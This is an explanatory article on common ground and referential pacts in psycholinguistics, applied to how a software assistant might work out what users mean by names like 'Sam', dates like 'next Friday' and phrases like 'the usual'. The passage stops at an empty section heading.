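# Common ground between user and assistant: working out what names, dates and "the usual" refer to

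## What common ground is and why short requests depend on it

Common ground is what two parties both believe and can each rely on the other to believe. The idea comes from the philosophy of language and from psychology, where it helps explain how people can say so little and still be understood. When a friend says "she's outside", the listener usually knows who has arrived without hearing a name. People now speak just as briefly to software assistants, which send messages, change calendars and place orders for them. Three ordinary requests show how much an assistant has to fill in.

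- "Text Sam I'm running late." The user's contacts may hold several people called Sam. The request also leaves out what the user is late for, and whether this Sam is expecting anyone.
- "Move it to next Friday." "It" could be a meeting, a delivery or a reminder. "Next Friday" could mean the coming Friday or the one after, and nothing settles whether the hour stays the same.
- "Order the usual." The dish, the shop, the quantity and the address are all missing. So is any assurance that the user and the assistant have the same habit in mind, or that there is a habit at all.

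An expression's referent is the person, thing, day or habit it picks out on a particular occasion. A colleague who had shared an office with the user for a year would work out most of the referents in the user's requests without asking. This is partly because she knows more about the user than a stranger does, and partly because the user chose the words knowing what she knows.

### Knowing the same thing is not enough

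Clark and Marshall, in *Reference Diaries* (1978), describe a short question that fails for lack of common ground. Ann and Bob both see the Marx Brothers film *Monkey Business* on Wednesday night, but neither notices the other. The next morning Ann asks Bob, "What did you think of the movie?" Although both know the film, Bob has no reason to connect "the movie" with it, and Ann had no good reason to expect that he would. If they had gone together, Bob would have understood the same question.

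The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. He writes "accept" because people can talk on an assumption they privately doubt. What a speaker presupposes is what that speaker believes to be common ground, and this belief can be wrong. In Stalnaker's example, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks, "how old is he?" He calls the context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and he points out that the difference may go unnoticed. "Move it to next Friday" goes wrong this way if the user means the dentist appointment and the assistant moves the team meeting.

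Common ground can form as people speak. When Alice says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, a listener who didn't know she had a sister normally accepts that she does, since people know whether they have sisters. Philosophers call this accommodation. It would be enough for an assistant to handle "remind me to call my sister", but it helps much less with "order the usual", because the assistant can accept that a usual order exists without knowing what it is.

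### The regress and how people escape it

The "and so on" in Stalnaker's definition raises a difficulty, which Clark and Marshall illustrate in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). Ann and Bob read together in a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. A later edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann then sees it too, recognises Bob's circle, and realises that he has no way of knowing she has seen the correction. Later she asks him, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?"

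Ann knows which film is on, and she knows that Bob knows. But Bob supposes that she still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he is very likely to think she means that one. She needs a further assurance, that Bob knows that she knows. Grant her that, and Clark and Marshall can construct a new mix-up one level higher. The recipe never runs out. What Ann seems to need is mutual knowledge, a term they take from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Two people, A and B, mutually know a proposition *p* when every line of this list is true:

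1. A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*.
2. A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that B knows that *p*.
4. The pattern continues without end.

If each line takes even a moment to check, Ann could never finish, and yet people produce phrases like hers in a few seconds.

She might check the first few lines and stop. Clark and Marshall accept that people may occasionally do this, but doubt that they normally do. They remark that people can easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth line. They also cite a study in which children described cartoons of people thinking about people thinking. No more than half of the twelve-year-olds could handle thoughts like the one in line 2, though children of six to eight already seem to use phrases with "the" correctly much of the time. Even four levels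 involve many separate propositions. By the count in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there are 30 for two people, 340 for four people, and more than 11,000 for ten.

Clark and Marshall's own answer is that people look for one piece of evidence that would justify the whole list. Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. If Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention at the same moment as she is, and that he reasons much as she does, the scene justifies every line of the list, so she doesn't need to work out any of them. Clark and Marshall adapt the general rule from the philosopher David Lewis. A situation G is a basis for mutual knowledge of *p* when both people have reason to believe that G holds, G indicates to each of them that both have reason to believe it, and G indicates *p* to both.

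The evidence comes in three main kinds, and the weaker it is, the more the speaker has to assume.

| Evidence | Example | What the speaker assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared perception | Both look at a candle, and Ann says "this candle" | Both attend at the same time and reason alike. If the moment has passed, Bob remembers it |
| Shared conversation | Ann says "I bought a candle", then "the candle" | All of the above, and Bob understood the first mention |
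| Shared community | One member of Stanford University says "the library" to another | Both know that they both belong, and everyone who belongs knows the library |

These kinds also combine. Once Ann has mentioned a candle, she can say "the wick" without introducing it first, because everybody knows that candles have wicks.

Even strangers can quickly establish each other's community membership. In the chapter *Common ground* of *Using Language* (1996), Clark reports an experiment he ran with Ellen Isaacs. In each of 32 pairs, one person told the other how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. Neither knew beforehand whether the other was a New Yorker. After only two cards, people could tell New Yorkers from outsiders 85 percent of the time, using clues such as whether a speaker named a building or described the picture.

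The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) argues that the regress is less of a threat than it appears, because a short formula can stand for all the lines and nobody has to verify them one by one. The harder question, according to the entry, is whether a person can actually have infinitely many beliefs. On its reading, Lewis avoided that question too, because he wrote about reasons to believe, and people have reason to believe many things they never come to believe. This version suits software rather well. It is unclear whether an assistant believes anything, but a short request depends on what the user has good reason to expect the assistant to have available. Psychologists also dispute how far people consult common ground as they speak, but that dispute does not affect the definition.

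### Diaries and telephone books

If people search for evidence of this kind, their memories must contain it. Clark and Marshall argued that listeners therefore need a record of events, which they called a reference diary. When Ann says "the movie", Bob has to find an event that involves the film, Ann and himself. They considered this more than most 1970s models of language understanding could handle, because those models treated memory like a telephone book, in which the listener looks up a description and finds the thing it belongs to. In their 1981 chapter they added an encyclopedia for community knowledge, with one chapter for what every American knows, another for what every Californian knows, and others for what psychiatrists or the homeowners of Palo Alto know.

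The diary explains why someone can know a lot about you and still be a stranger. Clark imagines a spy, Connie, who finds out as much about Ann as Ann's friend Ben knows. Ann still can't rely on any of that knowledge when she talks to Connie, because the two of them have never done or discussed anything together.

### How talk adds to common ground

Most new common ground comes from conversation, but saying something aloud doesn't guarantee that it becomes shared. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the word "grounding" for the exchange by which partners come to accept that something said has been understood, and so add it to their common ground. One person offers an utterance (the presentation phase), and the other gives evidence of having understood it (the acceptance phase).

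Their example comes from a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She hesitates and says, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan had spoken the whole question at the outset, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara showed that she had understood. Usually an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention is enough evidence of understanding.

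People stop checking that they understand each other once understanding reaches "a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which varies with the purpose. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time. To check a reference, a listener who hears about "that young gentleman from the park" may reply with a name, "Joe Wright you mean?", which shows whom he has identified and lets the speaker correct him. Checking takes longer in slower media. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people planning by email to meet at a restaurant, who may need several more messages or a telephone call before they consider the plan common ground.

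"Text Sam I'm running late" is a presentation in this sense, and the assistant's reply is its part in the acceptance. A reply such as "Texting Sam Ortiz that you're running late" works like "Joe Wright you mean?" if the user gets it before Sam gets the message. From "Done" alone, the user learns that a message went out but not who received it. Each check takes some of the user's time, so an assistant can't check everything.

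### What an assistant has in place of a shared life

An assistant has never met its user in person, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers a real limit. It argues that chatbots have no childhood, home town or profession, so they can build only limited personal common ground with people and share few communities with them. A nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk to a chatbot about leptons as she would to a colleague. The argument is stronger about what users can rely on than about what the software can handle. A chatbot may have plenty to offer on leptons, but the physicist still has no basis for counting on that, much as Ann had none for counting on Bob. With a particular user, the limit also depends on what the program keeps. The program may have up to five things to work with.

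- **The current conversation.** This is the nearest equivalent to talk between people. If the user mentioned lunch with Sam Ortiz two messages ago, both sides have that mention in front of them.
- **A user profile.** This holds settled facts such as a name, a home address, a language and a time zone. The user may have typed them in, or the software may have filled them in itself.
- **Stored memories.** These are notes from earlier conversations, and they come closest to a diary.
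- **Searchable personal records.** Mail, calendars, contacts and receipts are often the richest source. Very little in them happened between the user and the assistant.
- **A clock.** "Next Friday" has no starting point without today's date, and a language model can't read the date off its own training. The surrounding software has to supply it.

A fact from the conversation and a fact from the user's inbox can look identical to the model, but the user may not regard both as shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with a similar case. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but it isn't common ground between them, as it would have been if she had sent one joint email. An assistant that has read a hotel booking in the user's mail is in Fred's position. It and the user both know about the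 booking, but the user may not know that the assistant does. If the assistant proceeds as if they had discussed the trip, it creates false common ground, which means it treats as agreed or shared something the user never accepted or doesn't know the assistant holds. The booking can still help the assistant guess what the user means, but it is poor evidence that the user was relying on the assistant to know about it.

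Memories raise another problem, because a fact can be lost at any of three steps before it helps with a later request. For example, a user might tell the assistant in March, "Get me the lentil soup from Marta's, same as always on office days."

In the first step, the software selects the remark as worth keeping and writes a note to memory, perhaps "User likes lentil soup from Marta's." The note leaves out the office days, the date, and the fact that the user said this outright. The second step is retrieval. When the user types "Order the usual" in June, the software searches its notes for ones that match in wording or meaning and gives the model the results along with the request. The note doesn't contain the word "usual", so the search may miss it, or may also return an older note about pizza. In the third step, the model has to judge whether the note applies today and then fill in an order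 with a shop, a dish, a quantity and an address. If the user is working from home that day, the soup may be wrong even though the note is accurate.

When the assistant orders the wrong lunch, the user can't see whether the software saved a note badly, failed to find a good note, or found one and misapplied it, and each fault needs a different repair. Clark and Marshall were writing about human memory, but their diary model suggests what the software should save. "User likes lentil soup" is a telephone-book entry, which pairs a description with a thing. A diary entry would record that on a certain day in March the user asked for this soup, in those words, for office days. From that, the software can later work out what the user may fairly expect the assistant to remember. If the software inferred a note from receipts, it should mark the note as inferred, since the user took no part in making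 it. If the user answers, "No, I have the salad these days," the software has to correct the note as well as the order, or it will order the soup again next week.

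## Whose knowledge people use when they speak and interpret

A record of what a user may fairly expect an assistant to remember is useful only if users choose their words with that expectation in mind. Psychologists call shaping what one says to fit what a particular listener knows "audience design". If users do this, the shortness of a request is a clue to its meaning.

1. Speakers fit their words to what they believe the listener knows.
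2. The user believes that the assistant knows a certain fact.
3. So the user's words should be enough to identify the referent for a listener who knows that fact.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant helped the user plan a lunch with Sam Ortiz. The user's contacts also include Sam Patel, a plumber whom the user has never mentioned to the assistant. On Tuesday the user types "Text Sam I'm running late." A user who meant the plumber would probably have written "Sam the plumber", so "Sam" probably means Sam Ortiz. This inference is sensible but uncertain, because speakers adapt to their listeners only partly and often misjudge what a listener has understood.

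### How far speakers adapt

*Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* (Horton and Gerrig, 2005) begins with a telephone call between two friends who haven't spoken for some time. One is organising "Shana's shower" and mentions that "Jessica's going to help", which her friend understands without difficulty. The organiser would presumably have said something like "my friend Jessica Smith" to someone who might not know Jessica.

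Horton and Gerrig say the caller has two jobs. She has to judge whether her friend knows Jessica at all, because if she gets this wrong, her friend may ask "Who is Jessica?" She also has to decide whether the name "Jessica" is enough to identify her. If she gets that wrong, her friend will ask "Which Jessica do you mean?" An assistant can fail in the same two ways, by having no candidate for "Sam" or by having several.

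Friends know many of the same people, so the name that comes most easily to a caller will usually be clear to her friend. A smooth telephone call therefore doesn't prove that the caller considered what her friend knows. Keysar (1997) argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* that a fair test must keep the information the same and vary only whether both people share it.

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, used simple shapes to test whether speakers consider what their listener can see. For example, a speaker might have to describe a triangle while a smaller triangle is also in view. "The big triangle" helps if the listener can see both, but if only the speaker can see the smaller one, "the triangle" is enough and "big" may puzzle the listener. Speakers took this difference into account when they had plenty of time, but not when they were under time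 pressure. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say without regard to common ground and then check the plan for anything the listener couldn't follow. Hurrying leaves less time for that check, so a user who quickly types "Text Sam I'm running late" may not consider whether the assistant can tell which Sam they mean.

Even without time pressure, people adapt only partly to what their partner knows. In *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production* (Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller, 2016), 80 speakers each told a partner which object to move. In one arrangement, the target was an ordinary crayon, displayed alongside a trick crayon shaped like a Lego block. If both people had watched the experimenter draw with the trick crayon, both knew that there were two crayons, and speakers added a distinguishing word ("the longish crayon") 92 percent of the time. If only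 the speaker had watched, the partner would think there was one crayon, and "the crayon" would have been enough, but speakers still added the extra word 65 percent of the time. With no trick object present, they added it 26 percent of the time. The drop from 92 to 65 percent was less than half of the drop to 26 percent, so speakers had adjusted less than halfway to their partner's view.

Adding an unnecessary "longish" does little harm. It causes more trouble for an assistant when a user leaves out a needed word because the answer seems obvious. Speakers make both mistakes when they forget for a moment that the listener sees less than they do.

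Horton and Gerrig attribute such lapses to ordinary memory. They doubt that people keep the reference diary that Clark and Marshall proposed, partly because it would need so many entries. If Beth tells four colleagues that she is leaving her job, each would have to note that every other person there had heard and understood. Horton and Gerrig think people instead remember what struck them, for example that Alan looked shocked and David laughed. Meeting Alan later reminds them of the announcement. If nobody noticed Claire's reaction, meeting her may not remind them of it, and a speaker may forget that she was there.

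On this account, the listener acts as a reminder. A University of Edinburgh teaching page, *Common ground*, describes supporting experiments by Horton in which people retrieved a word such as "banjo" more easily when the partner they associated with it was present. The effect extended to categories, such as instruments for one partner and birds for another. If assistants act as reminders too, a user who mostly orders food through one will readily recall what they have said to each other about lunch, but may forget having told it about a sister's operation and explain it all again.

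### What listeners do with things the speaker cannot see

When the user makes a request, the assistant is the listener. Human listeners have trouble setting aside what only they know. In 1998 Keysar and his colleagues reported that distracted listeners tend to disregard common ground, and in 2000 they tracked listeners' eye movements to study how this happens.

In the first experiment in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), twenty people each sat across a grid of sixteen slots from a "director", who was in fact a research assistant. The director told them how to rearrange the objects in the grid. A few slots were closed on the director's side, so only the listener could see what was in them. In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles, and the smallest was in a closed slot. When the director asked the listener to move "the small candle", he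 could only have meant the smaller of the two candles he could see himself.

Listeners often looked at the hidden candle first. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than when the closed slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They reached for the hidden object in 23 percent of the trials where it competed with the right one, and moved it in 17 percent. Nobody reached for the irrelevant objects. Some listeners might have lost track of what the director could see, so in a second experiment 40 new listeners put the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves. They still reached for them in 20 percent of trials. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes interpret words from their own point of view, then correct the result using common ground.

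Common ground may also play some part earlier. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners in their second experiment looked more at the shared objects than at the hidden ones, as if preparing to choose among the shared ones. The arrangement also made mistakes easy, because the hidden candle fitted the word "small" better than the candle the director meant.

Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, removed that advantage by using identical objects. A speaker asked listeners to put a blue circle above "the red triangle" when there were two red triangles. If both people could see both triangles, listeners looked at each equally often. If only the listener could see one of them, listeners favoured the shared triangle from the earliest moments and chose it sooner. They still glanced at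 the private triangle more often than at an unrelated private object.

A defender of Keysar's view could answer that two identical triangles make the instruction obviously ambiguous, which prompts listeners to think about what the speaker can see. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, therefore tested sixteen listeners with instructions that were always unambiguous by the end, such as "pick up the big duck". Their method relies on people expecting the larger of a pair when they hear "big".

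If the display holds a big duck, a small duck and two unpaired objects, listeners can look to the big duck on hearing "big", before they hear the noun. If it also holds a big box and a small box, they have to wait for "duck". In the critical arrangement, the small box was hidden from the speaker, who saw only one box and so had no reason to call it "big". A listener can settle on the duck early in this case only by taking the speaker's view into account.

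The difference appeared 200 to 300 milliseconds after the word "big" began, which is close to the fastest that eyes can respond to speech. The listeners still had the small box in mind, however. Once they had identified the object, they glanced at the hidden item more often when it formed a pair with something else in the display. Only one trial in the whole experiment ended with a listener reaching for the wrong object. This is far below 23 percent, and a likely reason is that the hidden box never matched the speaker's words.

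### Weighing two views at once

These results stop looking contradictory if listeners use both points of view together. In 2016 Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson expressed this idea as a formula, which Mozuraitis and colleagues also explain. Write *w* for the speaker's words and *o* for an object that the speaker might mean. The probability that the speaker means *o* is then:

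P(*o* | *w*) ∝ α × P(*w* | *o*, own) × P(*o* | own) + (1 − α) × P(*w* | *o*, shared) × P(*o* | shared)

The first half describes the listener's own view, which includes everything the listener can see. It multiplies the chance that a speaker would use these words for this object by the chance that the object would come up. The second half repeats the calculation for the shared view. The weight α sets how much the listener's own view counts, from 0 (the listener uses only common ground) to 1 (the listener ignores common ground). The sign ∝ means that the results for all the objects must be scaled to add up to 1.

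To work through the three-candle example with invented numbers, suppose that any candle in view is equally likely to be mentioned. Suppose also that speakers say "the small candle" 90 percent of the time for the smallest candle in view, 10 percent of the time for a middle-sized one, and never for the largest. With α at 0.5, the probability is 62 percent for the candle the director means and 38 percent for the hidden candle, so the listener will usually choose correctly but will be tempted by the hidden one. With α at 0.9, the hidden candle's probability rises to 78 percent. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson found that a weight near the middle explained earlier experiments better than either extreme.

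Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, estimated the weight for people who took turns speaking and listening. They analysed data from 76 pairs. Speakers mentioned size 98 percent of the time when both partners could see two objects of the same kind, and 8 percent of the time when there was only one. When the second object was visible to the speaker alone, the figure was 66 percent. The weight on the speaker's own view is the value of α that solves

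0.66 = α × 0.98 + (1 − α) × 0.08

which is 0.64. For listening, the value that best matched people's eye movements was 0.27. The same people, in other words, seemed to lean on their own view when they spoke and on their partner's when they listened. Ryskin and colleagues treat the comparison cautiously, because they had to estimate the two weights in different ways. Both fell during the session, from 0.73 to 0.57 for speaking and from 0.43 to 0.20 for listening, so people came to consider their partners more. There was little sign that they adjusted to the habits of the particular partner they had.

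If users also speak mainly from their own view, an assistant that considers only common ground will misread them. Suppose the user is due to meet the plumber, Sam Patel, at the house at noon on Tuesday and has thought about little else all morning. "Sam" may then mean Sam Patel, even though Sam Ortiz is the only Sam the user and the assistant have discussed. The calendar would help here because it shows what is on the user's mind.

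The formula works less well when two people believe different things about the same situation. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), a speaker looked at four symbols on a screen, planned a description of one, and turned away. One of the other symbols then changed while only the listener was watching, and the speaker gave the description as planned. As in the duck experiment, the change could affect whether the word "large" was enough to identify the target. If listeners simply mixed the two views, they should have been fastest when both views allowed an early answer, slowest when neither did, and in between when the views differed.

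Listeners were slowest when the views differed, both in the first experiment, which involved 32 people, and in a second. Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners may stop anticipating when they notice a conflict, or may be unable to work with two incompatible pictures at once. The listeners did know what had happened. They still chose correctly 97 percent of the time when the views differed and the change affected the target or its possible partner, so that the description no longer quite fitted the screen.

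Such conflicts are common in an inbox. Suppose a dentist's office emails the user at nine to say that Thursday's appointment has moved to Friday. At ten the user, who hasn't read the message, types "Cancel my Thursday appointment." The assistant needs the user's outdated belief to identify the appointment and the current record to cancel the right booking. It should also tell the user that the date had changed, since the user might want to keep the new one.

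### Why people expect too much of those who know them

The argument's second premise is about what the user believes the assistant knows. Knowing someone well gives people more to rely on, but it can also make them careless. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) repeated the grid experiment with each director instructing a friend in one session and a stranger in another. Listeners moved the hidden object in 24 percent of trials with a friend and 15 percent with a stranger. They were about equally likely to glance at it (63 percent with a friend, 65 percent with a stranger), but they were slower to correct themselves with a friend.

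Savitsky and colleagues then tested speakers, including 24 couples who had been married for an average of 14 years. Each speaker read ten phrases aloud, trying to convey one of four possible meanings with each. "What have you been up to?" could express irritation that someone was late, interest in how they were, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess about a surprise party. The speaker's spouse and two strangers listened with their backs turned and chose a meaning.

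Husbands and wives understood each other no better than strangers did, but speakers expected their spouses to do better, rating their confidence at 6.3 out of 10 for a spouse and 5.0 for a stranger. Listeners made the same mistake, with ratings of 6.2 and 5.2. Confidence was not related to how well people had done, for either speakers or listeners. In a similar test with students, friends who knew each other well did slightly better than strangers, but the difference was too small to be conclusive, and speakers had expected a much larger one.

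The task depended entirely on tone of voice, so it gave spouses little chance to draw on their years together. Savitsky and colleagues accept that closeness can help, especially between people who share a narrow field, such as a chef and a sous-chef. They expect problems when people are just as confident about matters where they have less in common. Outdated knowledge also causes problems. The University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias*, about a study of children aged four to six, gives the example of someone who invites a friend to "my house" shortly after moving and forgets that the friend may not have the new address.

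A similar illusion can arise without friendship. In the *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* experiments, native Italian speakers overestimated how well they had understood a speaker's intent, and did so more for Spanish, which resembles Italian, than for a distant Chinese dialect. Familiar sounds seem to have made them feel they understood.

All these experiments paired people with people, so they can't show how large the effect is with software, but there are reasons to expect it. An assistant that has handled a user's lunches well for a year resembles the sous-chef, and the user may start to expect the same ease when the subject is family or work. The assistant also replies fluently whether or not it has kept anything from earlier conversations. A friend who was at the lunch will probably remember it, but the assistant may have saved no note of it, or the user may have switched off its memory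 and forgotten doing so.

Users can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who doesn't realise that the assistant can search their mail will explain more than necessary, which takes a few extra seconds, and may be startled when the assistant already has the details.

### An assistant that can read years of email

Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, argue that theories of conversation have focused too much on mutual knowledge. They propose that each person keeps separate pictures of their own knowledge and their partner's, and continually compares the two, with the differences being as useful as the overlaps. When a user asks "What time is my flight?", the question makes sense only because the user expects the assistant to know something the user doesn't.

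An assistant with access to a mailbox has four kinds of knowledge to keep apart. The table shows how each would apply to the request "Get me directions to the hotel."

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How it bears on "the hotel" |
|---|---|---|
| What the user knows | A hotel that a colleague recommended over coffee | The user may mean it, but the assistant can't find it |
| What the assistant holds | A hotel that appears only in an email the user hasn't read | The user can't mean it, unless they learned of it another way |
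| What both hold | A booking the user made in March, with the confirmation in the mailbox | The user may mean it, but may not be counting on the assistant to know |
| What the user knows the assistant holds | A hotel the two discussed yesterday | The user may mean it and expect the assistant to know |

The hidden candle belongs in the second row. The director didn't know it existed and couldn't have meant it, so listeners were wrong to reach for it. But the user knows about the March booking and could easily have it in mind, so an assistant that considered only common ground would discard the most likely answer.

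Private records may therefore help to identify a referent when they are evidence of what the user has in mind. The March booking is such evidence, and sometimes so is a message the user hasn't seen. If Sam Ortiz emailed ten minutes ago to say he has a table, the user may not know about the email but knows about the lunch, so the email makes it more likely that "Sam" means him. An unread message from a recruiter called Sam, who has never written before, should not affect the interpretation.

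The argument from audience design is still useful when the mailbox contains several candidates. Suppose the user discussed one hotel with the assistant yesterday and booked another in March without mentioning it. If the user meant the March hotel and thought the assistant knew only about the other, they would have had a reason to say more. The words "the hotel" alone are therefore evidence for the one they discussed, but only modest evidence, because speakers often forget to add what the listener needs. A check-in at the March hotel tonight could easily outweigh that evidence.

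Longer wording carries information too. *Joint inferences of speakers' beliefs and referents based on how they speak* (2018) describes a model that infers from a single utterance what the speaker is talking about, what she knows about the scene, and which expressions she prefers. The model's inferences closely matched people's judgements. By similar reasoning, a user who writes "the hotel in Leeds that I booked for the conference" probably doesn't expect the assistant to know about the booking.

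To apply this, the software needs to know which row of the table a fact belongs in, but it doesn't need an elaborate theory of the user's mind. Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a proposal that people keep only a yes-or-no record of whether they have discussed a topic with a given partner before. Horton and Brennan (2016), in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, likewise conclude that people's records of one another's perspectives are probably simple, and that ordinary cues can bring them back to mind.

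For each fact it holds, an assistant could record whether the user appears to know it and whether the two have discussed it. Whether the user knows it would often be a guess, because mail programs record that someone opened a message, not that they read it, and people learn things by telephone that they never see in writing.

Age makes the first mark even less reliable. A mailbox that goes back ten years may contain six people called Sam, most of whom the user has forgotten. A forgotten Sam is much like the hidden candle, because the user can no longer mean him, but his messages match the name as well as anyone's. So giving an assistant more mail can make it worse at finding the right Sam, unless the software gives old and isolated records much less weight than recent ones.

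Permission also limits which records the assistant should use. A user who connected a mailbox so that the assistant could track parcels hasn't obviously agreed to let it search old letters to a doctor for someone called Sam. Even a correct guess can do harm if other people hear it, as when a smart speaker in the kitchen announces "Texting Sam from the clinic" to the whole family. If the user has allowed the search and nobody else is listening, the assistant can name its source: "Directions to the Station Hotel, from the booking in your email." The user then learns that the assistant can see the booking, and can say if they meant a different hotel.

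## Referential pacts: how partners settle on what to call things

Once a user and an assistant have worked out which hotel "the hotel" is, they should need fewer words the next time. Two friends who spend a morning moving furniture soon say "the wobbly one" or "Grandma's" without having to explain which chair they mean. Psychologists call this convergence on the same words lexical entrainment. Many of them explain it by a referential pact ("conceptual pact" in the psychological literature), a temporary agreement between partners to call a thing by a certain name and think of it in a certain way. "The wobbly one" and "Grandma's" could be the same chair, but each name draws attention to something different about it.

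### How 41 words became eight

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, watched pacts form in sessions of about 25 minutes. They seated eight pairs of Stanford students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both students had the same twelve cards, each showing a figure from the Chinese puzzle Tangram, in which seven simple shapes combine into silhouettes. One student, the director, had his cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. The two could talk freely. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and the pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

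In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round he was calling it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. They spoke 3.7 times per figure at first and about once by the end.

The matchers helped settle on the descriptions. When one director said only "the rabbit", his matcher answered with a doubtful "uh", so he added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. She then said "okay". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe the director as proposing a description, which the matcher either accepts or resists until she gets a better one. In later rounds the director could reuse a description she had already accepted, and the exchanges became simpler.

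| Share of figures | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matcher accepted the first description as it stood | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| The matcher asked for more | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their names for figures only if the listener could answer back.

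Descriptions can also get shorter because fewer cards are left to choose from. In the first round, directors used on average 4.6 fewer words with each card they placed. If elimination explained all of the shortening, the drop would have been as large in the sixth round, when the cards ran out just as fast. Instead it was 0.4 words per card, because by then the pairs had names that worked however many cards were left.

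### Why people go on saying "penny loafer"

Unlike tangram figures, most things people mention have ordinary names. When referring to a shoe or a car, a speaker might choose afresh each time, using the shortest name that distinguishes it from whatever else is around. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested this idea in three card-matching experiments, published in 1996 as *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*.

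In the first experiment, pairs began with a single shoe among their cards and called it "the shoe". When other kinds of shoe were added, they switched to a name such as "the penny loafer". Speakers often kept the longer name after the other shoes were removed, even though "the shoe" would have been enough again. In the second experiment, they were more likely to keep it if they had used it many times. In the third, speakers who got a new partner after the other shoes were removed went back to "the shoe" more readily than those who stayed with the same partner.

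Brennan and Clark concluded that people choose words partly to suit the present situation and partly to follow what they have agreed with their current partner. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, point out that people commonly say more than they need to, which could explain why speakers kept saying "penny loafer" when they no longer had to be so specific. Ordinary habit could explain why frequent use makes a name stick. Neither explains why a change of listener should matter, so the third experiment, which tested this, provides most of the support for Brennan and Clark's conclusion.

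People may also repeat a partner's word because they have just heard it, with no agreement involved. *Priming and Conceptual Pacts in Overhearers' Adoption of Referring Expressions* describes an experiment in which people who were closely involved in a task took up the names they heard, while exposure alone had very little effect. This counts against simple echoing, but common ground also played only a small part in the names people chose, so the experiment doesn't fully support pacts either.

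A pact also differs from a dictionary meaning. Any English speaker can call a penny loafer a penny loafer, but "the ice skater" picks out a certain paper figure only for the two students who agreed on it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, reserve the word "convention" for names that a whole community shares and that outlast any one pair. If everyone in an office calls the printer "Gladys", that is a convention too, and a new employee can learn it from anybody there. Two partners can change their pact whenever they like, but two colleagues can't change the printer's name by themselves.

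### When a partner changes the name

If listeners rely on a pact, a sudden change of name should puzzle them. Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested this in *When conceptual pacts are broken*. A speaker working for the experimenters settled on names for objects with each listener, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a newcomer asked for the object again, using the old name or a new one, "the silver pipe". Listeners responded to the old name equally fast whoever said it. The new name slowed them in looking at the object only when the original speaker used it. The newcomer had never agreed to "the shiny cylinder", so listeners had no reason to read anything into her choice of words.

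Others doubted that the speaker's identity mattered much. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, describe an experiment that Barr and Keysar published in 2002. Listeners worked with one speaker in the room and heard another, recorded speaker through headphones. They found the object about 1.5 seconds faster when the live speaker used a name they had heard before. Whether they had heard it from the live speaker or the recording changed their time by only 50 milliseconds, a difference that could easily have been chance. But Barr and Keysar measured only when listeners finally settled on the object, so they could have missed a brief earlier effect.

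Kronmüller and Barr combined the results of ten eye-tracking experiments and found more agreement than the dispute had suggested. Much of the benefit of a familiar name is the same whoever says it, but listeners also do better, from the earliest moments, if the person repeating the name is the one who introduced it. When the name changes, listeners react first to the new name itself and only later allow for a speaker who never used the old one.

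When a user changes what they call something, the assistant has modest evidence that they mean something else. A user who has said "the Leeds trip" all week and now says "the conference" may mean a different event, or may mean the same one but now be thinking about their talk instead of the trains.

### When the task changes

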